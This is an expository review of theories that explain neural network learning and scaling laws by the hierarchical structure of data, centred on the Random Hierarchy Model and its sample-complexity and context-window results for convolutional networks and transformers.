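# Explaining Neural Network Learning by the Structure of the Data

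## Explaining learning by the structure of the data

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Deep learning means setting these parameters from examples, in networks that pass their input through a series of layers. Engineers do this with great success, but nobody can yet reliably calculate in advance how well a large network will perform after a given amount of training. Some researchers look for an explanation in the data. Photographs and sentences are full of regularities, and these researchers try to derive from these regularities what a network will learn, in what order, and from how many examples.

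### Training, test loss and scaling laws

A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels consists of 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, describes telling cats from dogs as the search for a map from those 30,000 numbers to a single 0 or 1. The loss measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones. Training lowers the average loss on a training set of examples by changing the network's parameters in many small steps. A low training loss proves little by itself, because the network could have memorised every picture. Researchers therefore also measure the test loss, which is the loss on examples held back from training.

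For a language model, the examples are sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. Text is never fully predictable, so even the best possible predictor has some loss. The excess loss is the model's loss minus that minimum.

Two quantities describe how efficiently a network learns. Its sample complexity is the number of training examples it needs to reach a stated accuracy. Its scaling law describes how its loss falls as the amount of training data grows. Over a wide range, the excess loss falls roughly as P^(−α), where P is the number of training examples or tokens and α is the exponent, which Favero (2025) writes as β in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*. Small differences in α greatly change how much data is needed. Halving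 the excess loss takes four times as much data when α = 0.5, but 2^10, or about a thousand, times as much when α = 0.1. Similar power laws hold for the number of parameters and the amount of computation. Companies use these laws to plan large training runs, but Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) report in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that no framework can robustly predict the exponents across realistic settings.

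The architecture of a network is its design, which determines what each part of it can read.

- In a multilayer perceptron, or fully connected network, every unit takes a weighted sum of all the units in the layer below and applies a simple nonlinear function to it.
- A convolutional network slides the same small filters over the whole input, so each unit reads only a local patch and detects its feature wherever the feature occurs.
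- A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and folds each new item into a memory of fixed size.
- A state space model, such as Mamba, is a modern recurrent network that can train on all steps of a sequence in parallel.
- A transformer, the design behind most large language models, keeps the earlier tokens available and uses a mechanism called attention to draw on any of them directly.

Networks also differ in how much their internal representation of the input changes during training. In feature learning, it changes substantially. In the lazy regime, the parameters barely move from their random starting values, and the network only recombines the features it started with. A very wide lazy network is equivalent to a kernel method, an older technique that compares a new input with each training example using a fixed similarity measure and adds up the results.

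### The curse of dimensionality

Classical statistical learning theory bounds the test loss by the training loss plus a penalty that grows with the range of functions the network can express and shrinks as P grows. These bounds hold for any distribution of data, and *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) names that generality as their main drawback in explaining deep learning. Favero recalls an experiment showing that large networks can learn completely random labels on their training pictures, even though networks of the same kind generalise well when the labels are real. Because capacity is the same in both cases, the labels can explain the difference in generalisation but capacity cannot.

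A calculation shows how much the data must contribute. If P points are spread evenly through a cube with sides of length 1 in d dimensions, each has a volume of 1/P around it, so its nearest neighbour is roughly P^(−1/d) away. Halving that distance takes twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a square, and 2^50 (about 10^15) times as many in 50 dimensions.

If the only assumption is that the right answer does not change too abruptly between nearby inputs, a learner can do little better than copy the answer of the nearest example. Its error is then proportional to its distance from that example, and the exponent α is at most 1/d, or 0.02 in 50 dimensions. The number of examples needed to reach a given error therefore grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which is known as the curse of dimensionality.

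Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, cite an estimate of about 50 for the effective dimension of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A generic task in 50 dimensions would require something like e^50 examples, which is more than 10^21, but ImageNet holds only about 10^7. Networks still learn to classify it, so the task must be very far from generic. The no-free-lunch theorem, from the 1990s, supports the same conclusion, since it shows that no single learning strategy can generalise on completely arbitrary data. Simon and colleagues point out that where deep learning works, it must be relying on features that the data have in common.

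### Older assumptions about data

Theorists have proposed several candidates for that structure. To succeed, a candidate must explain why deep networks outperform simpler learners, and in particular why having many layers helps.

The classical assumption about structure is smoothness. If the target function (the map from inputs to right answers) has m well-behaved derivatives, the error can fall as P^(−m/d), where P is the number of training examples and d is the input dimension. To avoid the curse of dimensionality, m has to grow in proportion to d. For the error to fall as P^(−1/2) in 50 dimensions, for example, the function would need 25 such derivatives. Favero considers that much smoothness implausible for real tasks.

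The manifold hypothesis reduces d instead. Photographs of one face under changing light and from changing angles occupy a thin curved surface, a manifold, inside the huge space of possible pixel values, and sample complexity then depends on the dimension of that surface. But for images, estimates of this dimension are routinely in the tens or hundreds, and the figure of 50 for ImageNet is already such an estimate. Even with better measurements, smoothness and low dimension would not fully explain the success of deep networks. Kernel methods can exploit both without learning features, yet they often do much worse than deep networks on real tasks, so deep networks must be using something else.

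A third assumption is that the answer depends on only a few directions in the input, meaning a few weighted sums of the input numbers. This assumption does give feature learning a role, because a network that learns features can find those directions, and its sample complexity then depends on how many there are rather than on d. But one hidden layer is enough for this, so the assumption doesn't explain why depth is useful.

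Locality is a more realistic assumption for images. The target is a sum of terms, each depending on one small patch of neighbouring pixels. Favero found that when convolutional networks learn such targets in the lazy regime, the exponent depends on the size of the filter, not the whole input, as long as the filter is at least as large as the patches. This gain came from locality, not from sharing one filter across positions. A sum over patches leaves out interactions between distant parts, such as the agreement of a verb with a subject many words earlier. To include these, Favero had one deep convolutional network generate the target and a second, with the same layout, learn it in the lazy regime. The number of examples needed again grew exponentially with the size of the input, even though the learner's design matched the task perfectly.

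Symmetry helps less than one might expect. A cat moved a few pixels to the left is still a cat, and building this knowledge into a learner can reduce the number of examples it needs by a factor of up to the number of equivalent versions. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10^4 possible shifts, which is a small factor compared with 10^15. Some richer symmetries, such as independent small shifts of different parts of a picture, can in principle reduce the number of examples exponentially, so this line of explanation remains open.

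One old idea does give depth a specific role. A compositional target is built from small functions that feed into other small functions, as in g(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), where no component takes more than two inputs. Deep networks can represent such functions with exponentially fewer parameters than shallow ones. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) derives a similar result for the number of training examples needed. When the network's capacity is controlled by limiting the size of its weights, that number is exponential only in the number of inputs to each component. Ordinary training may still fail to find a good solution, however, and Favero stresses that a network can represent a hierarchical task efficiently without learning it efficiently.

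### Writing down how the data arise

To find out what training achieves, theorists need data whose structure they know completely. They start by writing a generative model, an explicit random procedure that produces examples. They calculate statistics from this procedure, such as how often two symbols occur together, and use them to predict what a learner will pick up and after how many examples. Finally, they train real networks on the artificial data and compare the results with the predictions.

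Predicting learning from the statistics of the data can be quite simple. Suppose two tokens occur together slightly more often than chance, by a margin c. In a sample of P examples, the measured frequency fluctuates randomly by an amount of order 1/√P. The regularity is therefore distinguishable from noise only when P exceeds roughly 1/c², so a margin of 0.01 requires about 10,000 examples and a margin of 0.001 about a million. A learner that depends on this regularity cannot use it with far fewer examples, whatever its architecture.

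Cagnetta and colleagues call the use of such synthetic data, which has a long history, "the physicist's approach". The review *Neural networks* (2023) describes how successive models gradually added structure. The first had random inputs with random labels. Later models took the labels from a "teacher" network, and still later ones used inputs that derive from a few hidden coordinates or fall into clusters. Experimenters can change one property of an artificial model and hold the rest fixed, which they cannot do with English. However, a correct theory of the model may not apply to English unless English has the property in question.

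Three accounts of this kind have gone furthest:

- In the first, data have a hierarchy: rules build large units out of smaller ones, as in the Random Hierarchy Model, and a deep network learns by discovering which small units are interchangeable.
- In the second, the quanta model, prediction requires a great many separate pieces of knowledge, some needed constantly and most very rarely, and a network acquires them in order of how often they are useful.
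- The third turns on burstiness, the tendency of a word or topic to recur in clusters, which affects whether a network learns to use the examples in front of it or stores the answers in its weights.

### Is the cause in the data alone?

These accounts are appealing partly because they might remain useful when network designs change. Convolutional networks once dominated image recognition, and transformers have since matched or overtaken them. A result about the architecture of transformers may become less interesting when another design replaces them, whereas a result about language would apply to any network that learns language.

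Some safety researchers also want such results. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) observe in *You Are What You Eat* that most methods for making AI systems behave as intended work by shaping the training data, for example with selected demonstrations or human judgements of the system's answers. Developers who use these methods depend on a link between data and behaviour that they do not understand well. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, want to use synthetic data with a known hierarchy to test tools that read a network's internal workings, because researchers can check the tools' findings against the truth only on such data.

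Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) propose the boldest form of the idea in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*. Scaling laws appear across many domains and architectures, and the researchers hypothesise that if the phenomena behind these laws are truly universal, "they must reside in the data itself", because a learner can generalise only when the data contain patterns to discover. This reasoning establishes that structure in the data is necessary for learning, but separate evidence would be needed to show that it is sufficient to fix a scaling law's exponent.

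Some evidence suggests that training data can matter more than architecture. Simon and colleagues cite work on image generators in which a convolutional design and a transformer produced nearly identical pictures when given the same random noise. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) compared transformers with Mamba models, at sizes from about 60 to 420 million parameters, on several collections of text. It measured how a model's loss on one body of text relates to its loss on another, and found that the choice of training data affected that relation more than anything else it varied. This finding does not extend to efficiency, because two architectures can share the same relation between losses while one needs far more data or computation to reach any given point on it.

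The rival view is that the data and the network together determine what is learned. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that two networks can do equally well on the same training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. In that case, the training data alone have not determined what the network learned. Simon and colleagues also argue that the field needs both a theory of data and a theory of deep learning, in response to the claim that it needs only the first.

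Even the strongest results that explain learning by the structure of the data also depend on the network. Cagnetta and colleagues predicted, and then confirmed by experiment, that convolutional networks improve faster than transformers on the same hierarchical data. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) then predicted the data exponent of transformers from two measured statistics of real text, with no adjustable parameters. Their derivation assumes that the network quickly learns to make good use of as much context as its data allow. They expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks, kernel methods and models that only count short word sequences, which would again face the curse of dimensionality as the context grew.

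## Hierarchical data: how many labelled examples a deep network needs

A photograph of a cat shows a head and paws, the head has ears and eyes, and an ear consists of edges. Many arrangements of edges can make an ear, and many kinds of ear can belong to a cat. In 2023 Cagnetta and colleagues built a generative model with this kind of structure, the Random Hierarchy Model (RHM). It produces strings of symbols with class labels, and a network must learn to predict the label from the string. The researchers calculated how many labelled examples should be enough, and deep networks needed about that many.

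### The Random Hierarchy Model

The RHM is a simple kind of context-free grammar, which is a set of rules that each replace one symbol by a string of others, whatever stands next to it. Five numbers describe an RHM:

- n_c is the number of classes.
- L is the depth, meaning the number of rounds of replacement between the label and the input.
- s is the branching number. Every rule replaces one symbol by s symbols from the level below.
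- v is the vocabulary size, the number of different symbols at each level.
- m is the number of production rules for each symbol. The m strings that a symbol can produce are synonyms of one another.

To create a task, the experimenter draws the rules at random once and keeps them fixed. At each level, every symbol receives m strings of length s, and no two symbols share a string, so the grammar is unambiguous. Since only v^s strings of length s exist, m can be at most v^(s−1). Favero uses the ratio f = m/v^(s−1), which is the share of these strings that the grammar allows.

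To generate an example, the experimenter picks a class at random and replaces it with one of its m strings, then replaces each symbol in that string with one of its own m strings, for L rounds in total. Each string is chosen uniformly at random from the m options. A training example consists of the class label and the final string, which has d = s^L tokens. The intermediate symbols are hidden variables.

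A very small RHM has n_c = 2, L = 2, s = 2, v = 3 and m = 2. Call the classes A and B, the hidden symbols p, q and r, and the visible tokens x, y and z. The random draw might give these rules:

- A → pq or qr
- B → pr or rq
- p → xy or zx
- q → xx or yz
- r → yx or zz

Class A can produce pq. If p then becomes zx and q becomes yz, the input is zxyz. Class B can produce pr. If p becomes zx and r becomes yx, the input is zxyx. These two inputs differ only in the last token but belong to different classes. The input xyxx differs from zxyz in all four positions but still belongs to A, because xy is a synonym of zx and xx is a synonym of yz. A learner that copied the label of the most similar example would often be wrong.

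The RHM also lacks the kinds of structure that older theories relied on. Changing one token can change the label, so the target is not smooth. The label depends on all d tokens, so a few directions in the input are not enough to predict it. When f = 1 and n_c = v, every possible string of d tokens occurs, so the data do not lie on a low-dimensional surface.

### Possible inputs and needed examples

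Every symbol above the bottom level involves one choice among m rules. The tree contains 1 + s + s² + … + s^(L−1) such symbols, which adds up to (d−1)/(s−1). The number of different inputs is therefore

P_max = n_c m^((d−1)/(s−1)).

In the small example this is 2 × 2³ = 16, out of the 81 strings that three tokens can form in four positions. P_max grows exponentially with the input length d.

Cagnetta and colleagues defined the sample complexity P* as the smallest training set that brings the test error below a tenth of the error of random guessing. For deep convolutional networks they measured

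P* ≈ n_c m^L.

*How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (2024) reports that the constant in front of this expression is about one. The depth L grows as the logarithm of the input length d, and m^L equals d^(ln m/ln s), so the number of examples grows as a power of d, not exponentially.

When v = n_c = m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, each input has 8 tokens, and there are 8 × 8⁷ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. A deep network needs about 8 × 8³ = 4,096 labelled examples, or one in every 4,096 possible inputs. Adding a fourth level doubles the input length to 16 tokens and raises the number of possible inputs to about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, but the number of examples needed rises only to about 32,768.

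### Finding synonyms by counting

The small grammar shows how so few examples can be enough. The table lists its 16 inputs according to their first two tokens.

| First two tokens | Hidden symbol | Inputs in class A | Inputs in class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| xy | p | 2 | 2 |
| zx | p | 2 | 2 |
| xx | q | 2 | 0 |
| yz | q | 2 | 0 |
| yx | r | 0 | 2 |
| zz | r | 0 | 2 |

Synonyms have identical counts because, once the hidden symbol is fixed, the choice between them is unrelated to the label or the rest of the input. A learner can therefore sort the six pairs into three groups by counting, without seeing p, q or r. If it then replaces each pair with its group's name, the four tokens become two symbols, and it has only four combinations left to learn: pq, qr, pr and rq.

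In a larger RHM, the differences between the counts are much smaller and are hard to detect in a limited training set. Cagnetta and colleagues worked out how many examples are needed to detect them. Among inputs with a particular string μ of s tokens in a particular position, let f(α|μ) be the fraction that belong to class α. If strings were spread evenly over the classes, every f(α|μ) would equal 1/n_c. Because the rules are random, the strings are spread slightly unevenly, and the deviation from 1/n_c is the signal the learner needs.

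The size of the signal follows from counting paths through the tree. Between class α and the string at the bottom lie L choices among m rules, which makes m^L paths. These lead to mv different strings, so each string receives m^L/(mv) paths on average. If the choices are treated as independent, the actual number differs from this average by about its square root. Relative to the average, the signal is therefore

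(m^L/(mv))^(−1/2).

The noise comes from having only P examples. On average, P/(n_c m v) of them belong to class α and have μ in the chosen position, and this number also fluctuates by about its square root. The relative noise is

(P/(n_c m v))^(−1/2).

Signal and noise are equal when P/(n_c m v) = m^L/(mv), which gives P = n_c m^L, the measured sample complexity. The vocabulary size v cancels out, which agrees with the finding that P* did not depend on it. A longer calculation that drops the independence assumption gives the same answer when m and n_c are large.

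With v = n_c = m = 8 and L = 3, the 512 paths from a class spread over 64 pairs, or 8 per pair on average, so the signal is about 35 per cent of the average. A training set of 4,096 examples contains on average 8 with a given class and a given pair in a given position, so the noise is also about 35 per cent. With 400 examples, the average count is below one and the noise exceeds 100 per cent.

After the learner has grouped the bottom strings, it faces an RHM with one level fewer, which is easier. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, explain the cost as a factor of m for every rule that still separates a string from the label. In the example, the three levels need about 4,096, 512 and 64 examples, starting from the bottom. A training set that is large enough for the bottom level is therefore large enough for the whole tree. (In next-token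 prediction another token takes the place of the label, and the higher levels become the harder ones.)

### Does training find the same solution?

Cagnetta and colleagues calculated the first step of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, for a simplified two-layer network that reads only one string of s tokens. This step uses the same counts as the table above. It changes the weights for a string μ according to how often μ occurs with each class in the training set, compared with an even spread over the classes. With enough examples, synonyms have equal counts and receive equal changes, so the network can no longer tell them apart. In experiments with this simplified network, this happened at about n_c m^L examples.

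In this calculation, combining the evidence from all positions does not reduce the number of examples a convolutional network needs, because averaging over positions weakens the signal and the noise by the same factor. A procedure that alternates single training steps with explicit clustering compares strings on all classes at once and needs about √n_c m^L examples, or roughly 1,450 instead of 4,096 in the worked case. Whether ordinary training can match this is an open question.

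To test whether the correlations are necessary, the researchers removed them by choosing rules under which every string, at every level and position, is equally common in all classes. The data were still hierarchical, and the layout of the convolutional networks still matched the hierarchy. But the networks' test error stayed close to that of random guessing even when they trained on more than 90 per cent of all possible inputs, especially with vocabularies of more than two symbols. The simplest case of this altered model is the parity problem, the task of determining whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even, which gradient-based training is known to handle badly.

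A hierarchy by itself therefore does not make a task learnable. Li and Mossel proved a similar result in *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions* (2025). They studied functions built by nesting nonlinear functions of separate, independent inputs. Small random changes to the input easily change the output of such functions, and this sensitivity sets a lower limit on the number of examples neural networks need to learn them. The RHM avoids this problem because its random rules almost always leave some correlation between small parts of the input and the label.

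### Which networks follow the law

Cagnetta and colleagues trained several kinds of network on many random instances of the RHM. The networks were wide enough that adding units no longer helped.

On tasks with L = s = 2 and v = n_c = m, two-layer fully connected networks needed a number of training examples equal to a fixed fraction of P_max to reduce the test error to even 70 per cent of the guessing error. The number of examples they need therefore grows exponentially with the length of the input.

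The researchers trained deep convolutional networks with L + 1 layers and filters that covered exactly s symbols. Test error stayed near the guessing level when there were few examples, then dropped steeply at a particular training-set size. This size followed n_c m^L as the researchers varied the vocabulary, the number of synonyms, the depth and the number of classes.

Deep fully connected networks have no built-in information about which tokens belong together. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), an earlier account of this work, listed them among the open questions. In later experiments they also learned the task, but needed about s^L times as many examples as networks whose layout matches the hierarchy, where s^L is the input length d. In the worked case, that is about 33,000 examples, or 0.2% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. Making the fully connected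 networks deeper than the hierarchy changed little. A matching layout therefore reduces the number of examples needed, but it isn't required to avoid exponential growth in that number.

Depth alone was not enough either. In the lazy regime, convolutional networks with the matching layout still had a substantial test error even when they trained on nearly all possible inputs. With few examples, they did as well as networks that learn features, because they too can use correlations between the label and small parts of the input. But their features barely change, so they cannot then replace synonyms with a common symbol and repeat the process one level higher.

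The researchers also looked for the synonym groups inside trained networks, using a measure called synonymic sensitivity. They replaced every string at one level with a random synonym, recorded how much the activity of a given layer changed, and divided this by the change that an unrelated input causes. A value near 1 means the layer responds to synonyms as if they were unrelated, and a value near 0 means it does not distinguish them.

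As the training set grew, the sensitivity fell from about 1 to about 0. The fall came at very different training-set sizes P for different vocabularies and depths, but the curves coincided when P was divided by n_c m^L. In a network trained on the worked case, the second layer and all later ones were insensitive to swaps of bottom-level synonyms, the third layer and all later ones were insensitive to swaps one level up, and so on. Insensitivity at every level appeared at about the same training-set size, as one would expect if the bottom level is the bottleneck, and the test error fell at that size too.

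This agreement is good evidence that the networks solve the task by grouping synonyms. The RHM's connection to photographs is looser. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in 10 classes, the researchers assumed L = 3 and m between 5 and 15 synonyms per feature. The law then gives about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, comparable to what a modern convolutional network needs. But nobody measured L or m in the photographs, and the range is wide.

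### From earlier tree models to a proof

The idea that deep learning suits tree-like data is older than the RHM. In *Deep Learning and Hierarchical Generative Models*, Mossel (2016) borrowed a model from evolutionary biology in which the tree connects whole examples, as a family tree connects species, rather than the parts of a single example. Each example inherits a string, like a stretch of DNA, with random errors, and the learner knows the labels of only some examples. Mossel calls an algorithm "shallow" if it uses only simple summary statistics of the labelled data, such as how often each letter occurs with each label. For some error rates, shallow algorithms can hardly do better than guessing, while an efficient algorithm that uses all the data recovers the tree and the labels. Mossel warns that these models are not suitable for images or language, and the "deep" algorithm is not a neural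 network trained in the usual way.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2018), in *A Provably Correct Algorithm for Deep Learning that Actually Works*, studied a model closer to the RHM. It first generates a coarse picture whose "pixels" stand for things such as sky or grass. It then replaces each of these with a patch of finer elements, and repeats this until it reaches real pixels. As in the RHM, no patch belongs to two parents and all permitted patches are equally likely. Their algorithm builds a convolutional network from the bottom up. It clusters the patches, trains a small two-layer network to predict the label from them, keeps the representation it learns, and repeats these steps one level higher.

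They proved that the algorithm works under assumptions they called "admittedly strong". On CIFAR photographs, which violate these assumptions, it performed roughly as well as an ordinary convolutional network without special tuning. The RHM added random rules, which make it possible to calculate how strong the correlations typically are and, from that, how many examples a network needs.

For the RHM, the law n_c m^L was at first supported by experiments, a signal-to-noise argument and a calculation for one training step. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) then proved, in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, that a deep convolutional network can learn the task from about m^L examples. They train the network one layer at a time, starting at the bottom. Each layer learns to predict the label from just the first group of s symbols, before the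 layers above it are used.

Each layer applies a fixed random nonlinear function followed by a trainable linear map, so its training problem has a single best solution, which gradient descent finds. For a string μ, that solution gives approximately the list of class probabilities f(α|μ) used in the counting argument. Synonyms receive nearly the same list, which the next layer takes as its input symbol. The main difficulty in such a proof is that small errors in the lower layers could grow as they pass through the upper ones. Ren and colleagues showed that making the upper layers more precise requires only slightly more accuracy in the lower ones, so the errors do not grow too large.

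The theorem assumes that the branching number s is known, the network's layout matches the tree, and the rules are unambiguous. It also requires that no permitted string is too rare and that non-synonymous strings have sufficiently different class probabilities. Random rules satisfy these last two conditions with high probability, at least in the parameter range the researchers checked.

The result describes how the number of examples needed grows with the size of the task. It would be a poor guide to the actual number, because the bound includes a factor of v²m², which alone is 4,096 in the worked case. The proof also does not cover ordinary training, which adjusts all layers together. It shows only that deep networks succeed, and the claim that shallow networks need exponentially many examples still rests on experiments and informal arguments.

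Daniely proved a related result for hierarchies of any depth in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026). According to Ren and colleagues, the network in Daniely's proof receives the correct intermediate results during training, whereas the network in theirs receives only inputs and labels.

### Varying trees and ambiguous strings

Unlike strings in the RHM, sentences do not all have the same tree shape. A noun phrase may have two words or ten, so a reader has to work out which words belong together, which linguists call parsing. The RHM requires no parsing because the first s tokens always form one group and the next s tokens another. It also makes all rules equally likely and gives every string only one possible parent. Greenspan and colleagues note that the RHM's regular shape and lack of ambiguity make it easy to analyse. The law might therefore fail for data without these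 properties, such as language.

Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, tested this by letting the tree vary. In their version, each symbol has m₂ rules that produce two symbols and m₃ rules that produce three. A sentence can have any length from 2^L to 3^L, and the number of possible trees grows exponentially with its length. Mixing the two kinds of rule also makes strings ambiguous. If one rule produces abc and another produces ab, a learner that sees abc cannot tell whether it is one unit or whether ab is a unit and c begins the next. Similarly, the English words "the complex houses" can be a noun phrase or a noun followed by a verb.

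Counting still works, with two additions. The learner measures how strongly each pair and each triple of neighbouring tokens correlates with the label, averaged over all positions. When the vocabulary is large, pairs that form a real unit correlate with the label much more strongly than accidental neighbours do. A triple may correlate strongly only because it contains a real pair, so the learner subtracts the pairs' contribution before it groups the triples. It then marks every place where a hidden symbol could be and repeats the procedure one level up. Some marks are wrong, but their effect is negligible when the vocabulary is large.

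The resulting prediction for the number of examples, when there are v classes, is

P* ≈ (2/p²)^(L−1) · v · m₃ · m₂^(L−1),

where p is the probability that a symbol produces two symbols and not three. For p = 1/2 the first factor is 8^(L−1). Compared with the fixed tree, m₃ m₂^(L−1) takes the place of m^L, and the additional factor is the price of not knowing the tree. The rules that produce triples are far more numerous than those that produce pairs, but m₃ enters only once. The network can learn from those branches of the tree that split in two at every level except the last, where the correlations are strongest. The number of examples is still a power of the typical sentence length and not an exponential.

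Parley and colleagues trained convolutional networks on three versions of the task that differed in ambiguity. For a grammar with three levels that allows a quarter of all pairs and triples, the formula predicts that P* grows as v⁵. The learning curves for different vocabularies coincided when P was divided by v⁵, as predicted. When the grammar allowed 60 or 80 per cent of pairs and triples, many sentences fit several labels, so no classifier could always be right. The networks' loss fell to the theoretical minimum in these cases. In the version with little ambiguity, transformers followed the same law as convolutional networks, with a different constant factor.

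This answers much of the objection about fixed trees and parsing, although the hierarchies in these experiments had only a few levels. The formula for neural networks is still a conjecture. The researchers proved that their counting algorithm finds the rules when the vocabulary is large, but they did not prove that a network trained by gradient descent does the same.

The assumption that all rules are equally likely is easier to relax. Cagnetta and colleagues suggested unequal frequencies as an extension, which they expected might produce several characteristic training-set sizes instead of one. In later work, the rules at one level have power-law frequencies.

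Even with varying trees, every branch in the model has the same number of levels, and no symbol can produce, even through several rules, another symbol of its own kind. Such recursion is common in English, where a noun phrase can contain a relative clause that contains another noun phrase. Korchinski and colleagues list recursive rules and rules that depend on the surrounding context among the extensions that would bring the theory closer to language and images.

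## Hierarchical data: why more text lets a model use longer context

Language models learn to predict tokens from other tokens, without class labels, so any hidden structure they find must come from the text itself. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) applies the RHM to this task. The network takes all but the last of the d = s^L tokens as input and assigns a probability to every candidate for the last one. The symbol at the top of the tree, formerly the class label, becomes another hidden variable with v possible values.

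The small grammar of the previous section illustrates the task. Suppose the first three tokens are xxy. Given only the y, the last token could be z or x, because both yz and yx begin with y. The pair xx rules out z, because xx comes from q, a q in first place is always followed by r, and r can produce yx but not yz. The last token must therefore be x. The context yzy leads to the same answer, because yz is a synonym of xx, while yxy and zzy both lead to z.

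### Counting contexts or inferring hidden symbols

The simplest learner, an n-gram model, counts how often each token follows each complete context. It treats xxy and yzy as unrelated, so both must appear in the training data. The number of different blocks of s^ℓ tokens is v m^((s^ℓ−1)/(s−1)), which grows exponentially with block length, as the number of possible inputs does in classification. With v = 16, m = 4 and s = 2, there are 1,024 blocks of 4 tokens, 262,144 blocks of 8 and about 17 billion blocks of 16.

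A learner that knew the hidden symbols would have a much easier task. Once it knows the hidden symbol above a group of tokens, the exact tokens in the group carry no further information about the last token. It needs only the s−1 siblings of the last token (the tokens that the same rule produced), the s−1 siblings of each hidden symbol on the path up from the last token, and the root. Cagnetta and colleagues count (s−1)L + 1 variables in total. For s = 2 and L = 4, that is 5 variables, compared with 15 tokens in the context. The root symbol and one rule at each of the L levels determine these variables and the last token, so the example has only v m^L = 4,096 possible combinations.

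### How far a training set reaches

The learner has no direct access to the hidden symbols, but it can infer them the same way as in classification. For any given last token, synonyms all occur with it equally often, so a learner can group them once these correlations stand out from the sampling noise. The strength of the correlations depends on distance in the tree.

Let k be the number of production rules on the path between two tokens. For siblings, k = 1. For cousins, k = 3, because the path runs through the rules of both parents and of the grandparent. Each further level adds two rules. If two positions were independent, a given pair of tokens would occur there with frequency 1/v². The random rules raise or lower this frequency, typically by a fraction

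√(v(1−f)/m^k)

of its value, where f = m/v^(s−1) is again the share of strings that the grammar allows. The correlation therefore shrinks by a factor of √m with each rule on the path, and by a factor of m with each level of the tree. It vanishes when f = 1, because every sequence is then equally likely and the earlier tokens reveal nothing about the last one.

In P examples, a given pair of tokens appears about P/v² times at the two positions, so the relative noise, calculated as for classification, is v/√P. Signal and noise are equal when P = v m^k/(1−f). Writing k = 2ℓ + 1, where ℓ is the depth of the hidden symbols that the learner can infer, gives the thresholds

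P_ℓ = v m^(2ℓ+1)/(1−f).

Cagnetta and Wyart interpret the main factor as a count of choices, with v choices for the common ancestor of the two tokens and m for each rule on the path between them.

To find synonyms, the learner has to correlate the last token with whole strings of s tokens. These correlations are weaker than those between single tokens, but the noise is smaller by the same factor, so the threshold does not change. As in classification, the levels above are then easier, so P_ℓ examples are enough to infer all the relevant hidden symbols within the final s^(ℓ+1) tokens.

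For v = 16, m = 4 and s = 2, f is 1/4. At ℓ = 0, the learner uses only the sibling of the last token and needs no hidden symbol.

| Depth ℓ | Preceding tokens in use | Examples needed, P_ℓ | Distinct blocks an n-gram model must count | Average number of candidates left for the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 85 | 64 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 3 | 1,365 | 1,024 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 7 | 21,800 | 262,144 | 1.4 |
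| 3 | 15 | 350,000 | 17 billion | 1.3 |

Each level needs m² = 16 times as many examples as the one before, so the highest level now limits learning, rather than the lowest as in classification. A model with 10,000 training examples can use only three preceding tokens, even if its input contains fifteen. The training set size P thus sets an effective context window, which in this example grows as P^(1/4). For short blocks, inferring hidden symbols has no advantage over counting. But at 8 tokens, inference needs about 12 times fewer examples than there are blocks to count, and at 16 tokens about 49,000 times fewer.

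The calculation shows when the correlations become detectable, and Cagnetta and colleagues assume that a network discovers each level at that point. Nobody has proved this for networks trained by gradient descent, so the evidence for it is experimental. They apply the thresholds to transformers because convolutional networks, which reuse their filters at every position, reach the higher levels with less data.

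### From steps to a power law

The loss at each stage is roughly the logarithm of the number of last tokens that remain possible. Without any context, all v tokens are possible. Once the learner knows the siblings, the true last token is still possible, and each wrong one remains possible only if the grammar allows the resulting string, which has a probability of about f. With each further level, the gap between the number of remaining wrong candidates and its minimum is multiplied by about f.

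Each level therefore multiplies the required data by m² and the excess loss by f. Over many levels, the steps follow a power law, P^(−α), with

α = log(1/f)/(2 log m).

In the example, the excess loss falls by a factor of 4 whenever the data grow by a factor of 16, so α = 1/2. The power law applies only once few wrong candidates are left. Before that, the loss falls in proportion to the logarithm of P.

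Cagnetta and Wyart point out that this result reconciles two observations about language models. Particular skills sometimes appear abruptly at a certain scale, while the overall loss improves smoothly. In the RHM, the smooth trend is the sum of abrupt steps. The idea that the context window grows with the data does not depend on the RHM, and Cagnetta and colleagues later used this idea to predict exponents for real text.

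### Transformers learn in stages

Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers with three attention layers on RHM data with L = 3, s = 2 and v = 32. With m = 8, the theory predicts steps at about 340, 22,000 and 1.4 million examples, and the test loss did fall in steps near these sizes. They also trained networks that could read only part of the context. The loss of these networks followed the same curve at first, then stopped falling however many examples they received. The later drops in the loss therefore came from using more distant tokens.

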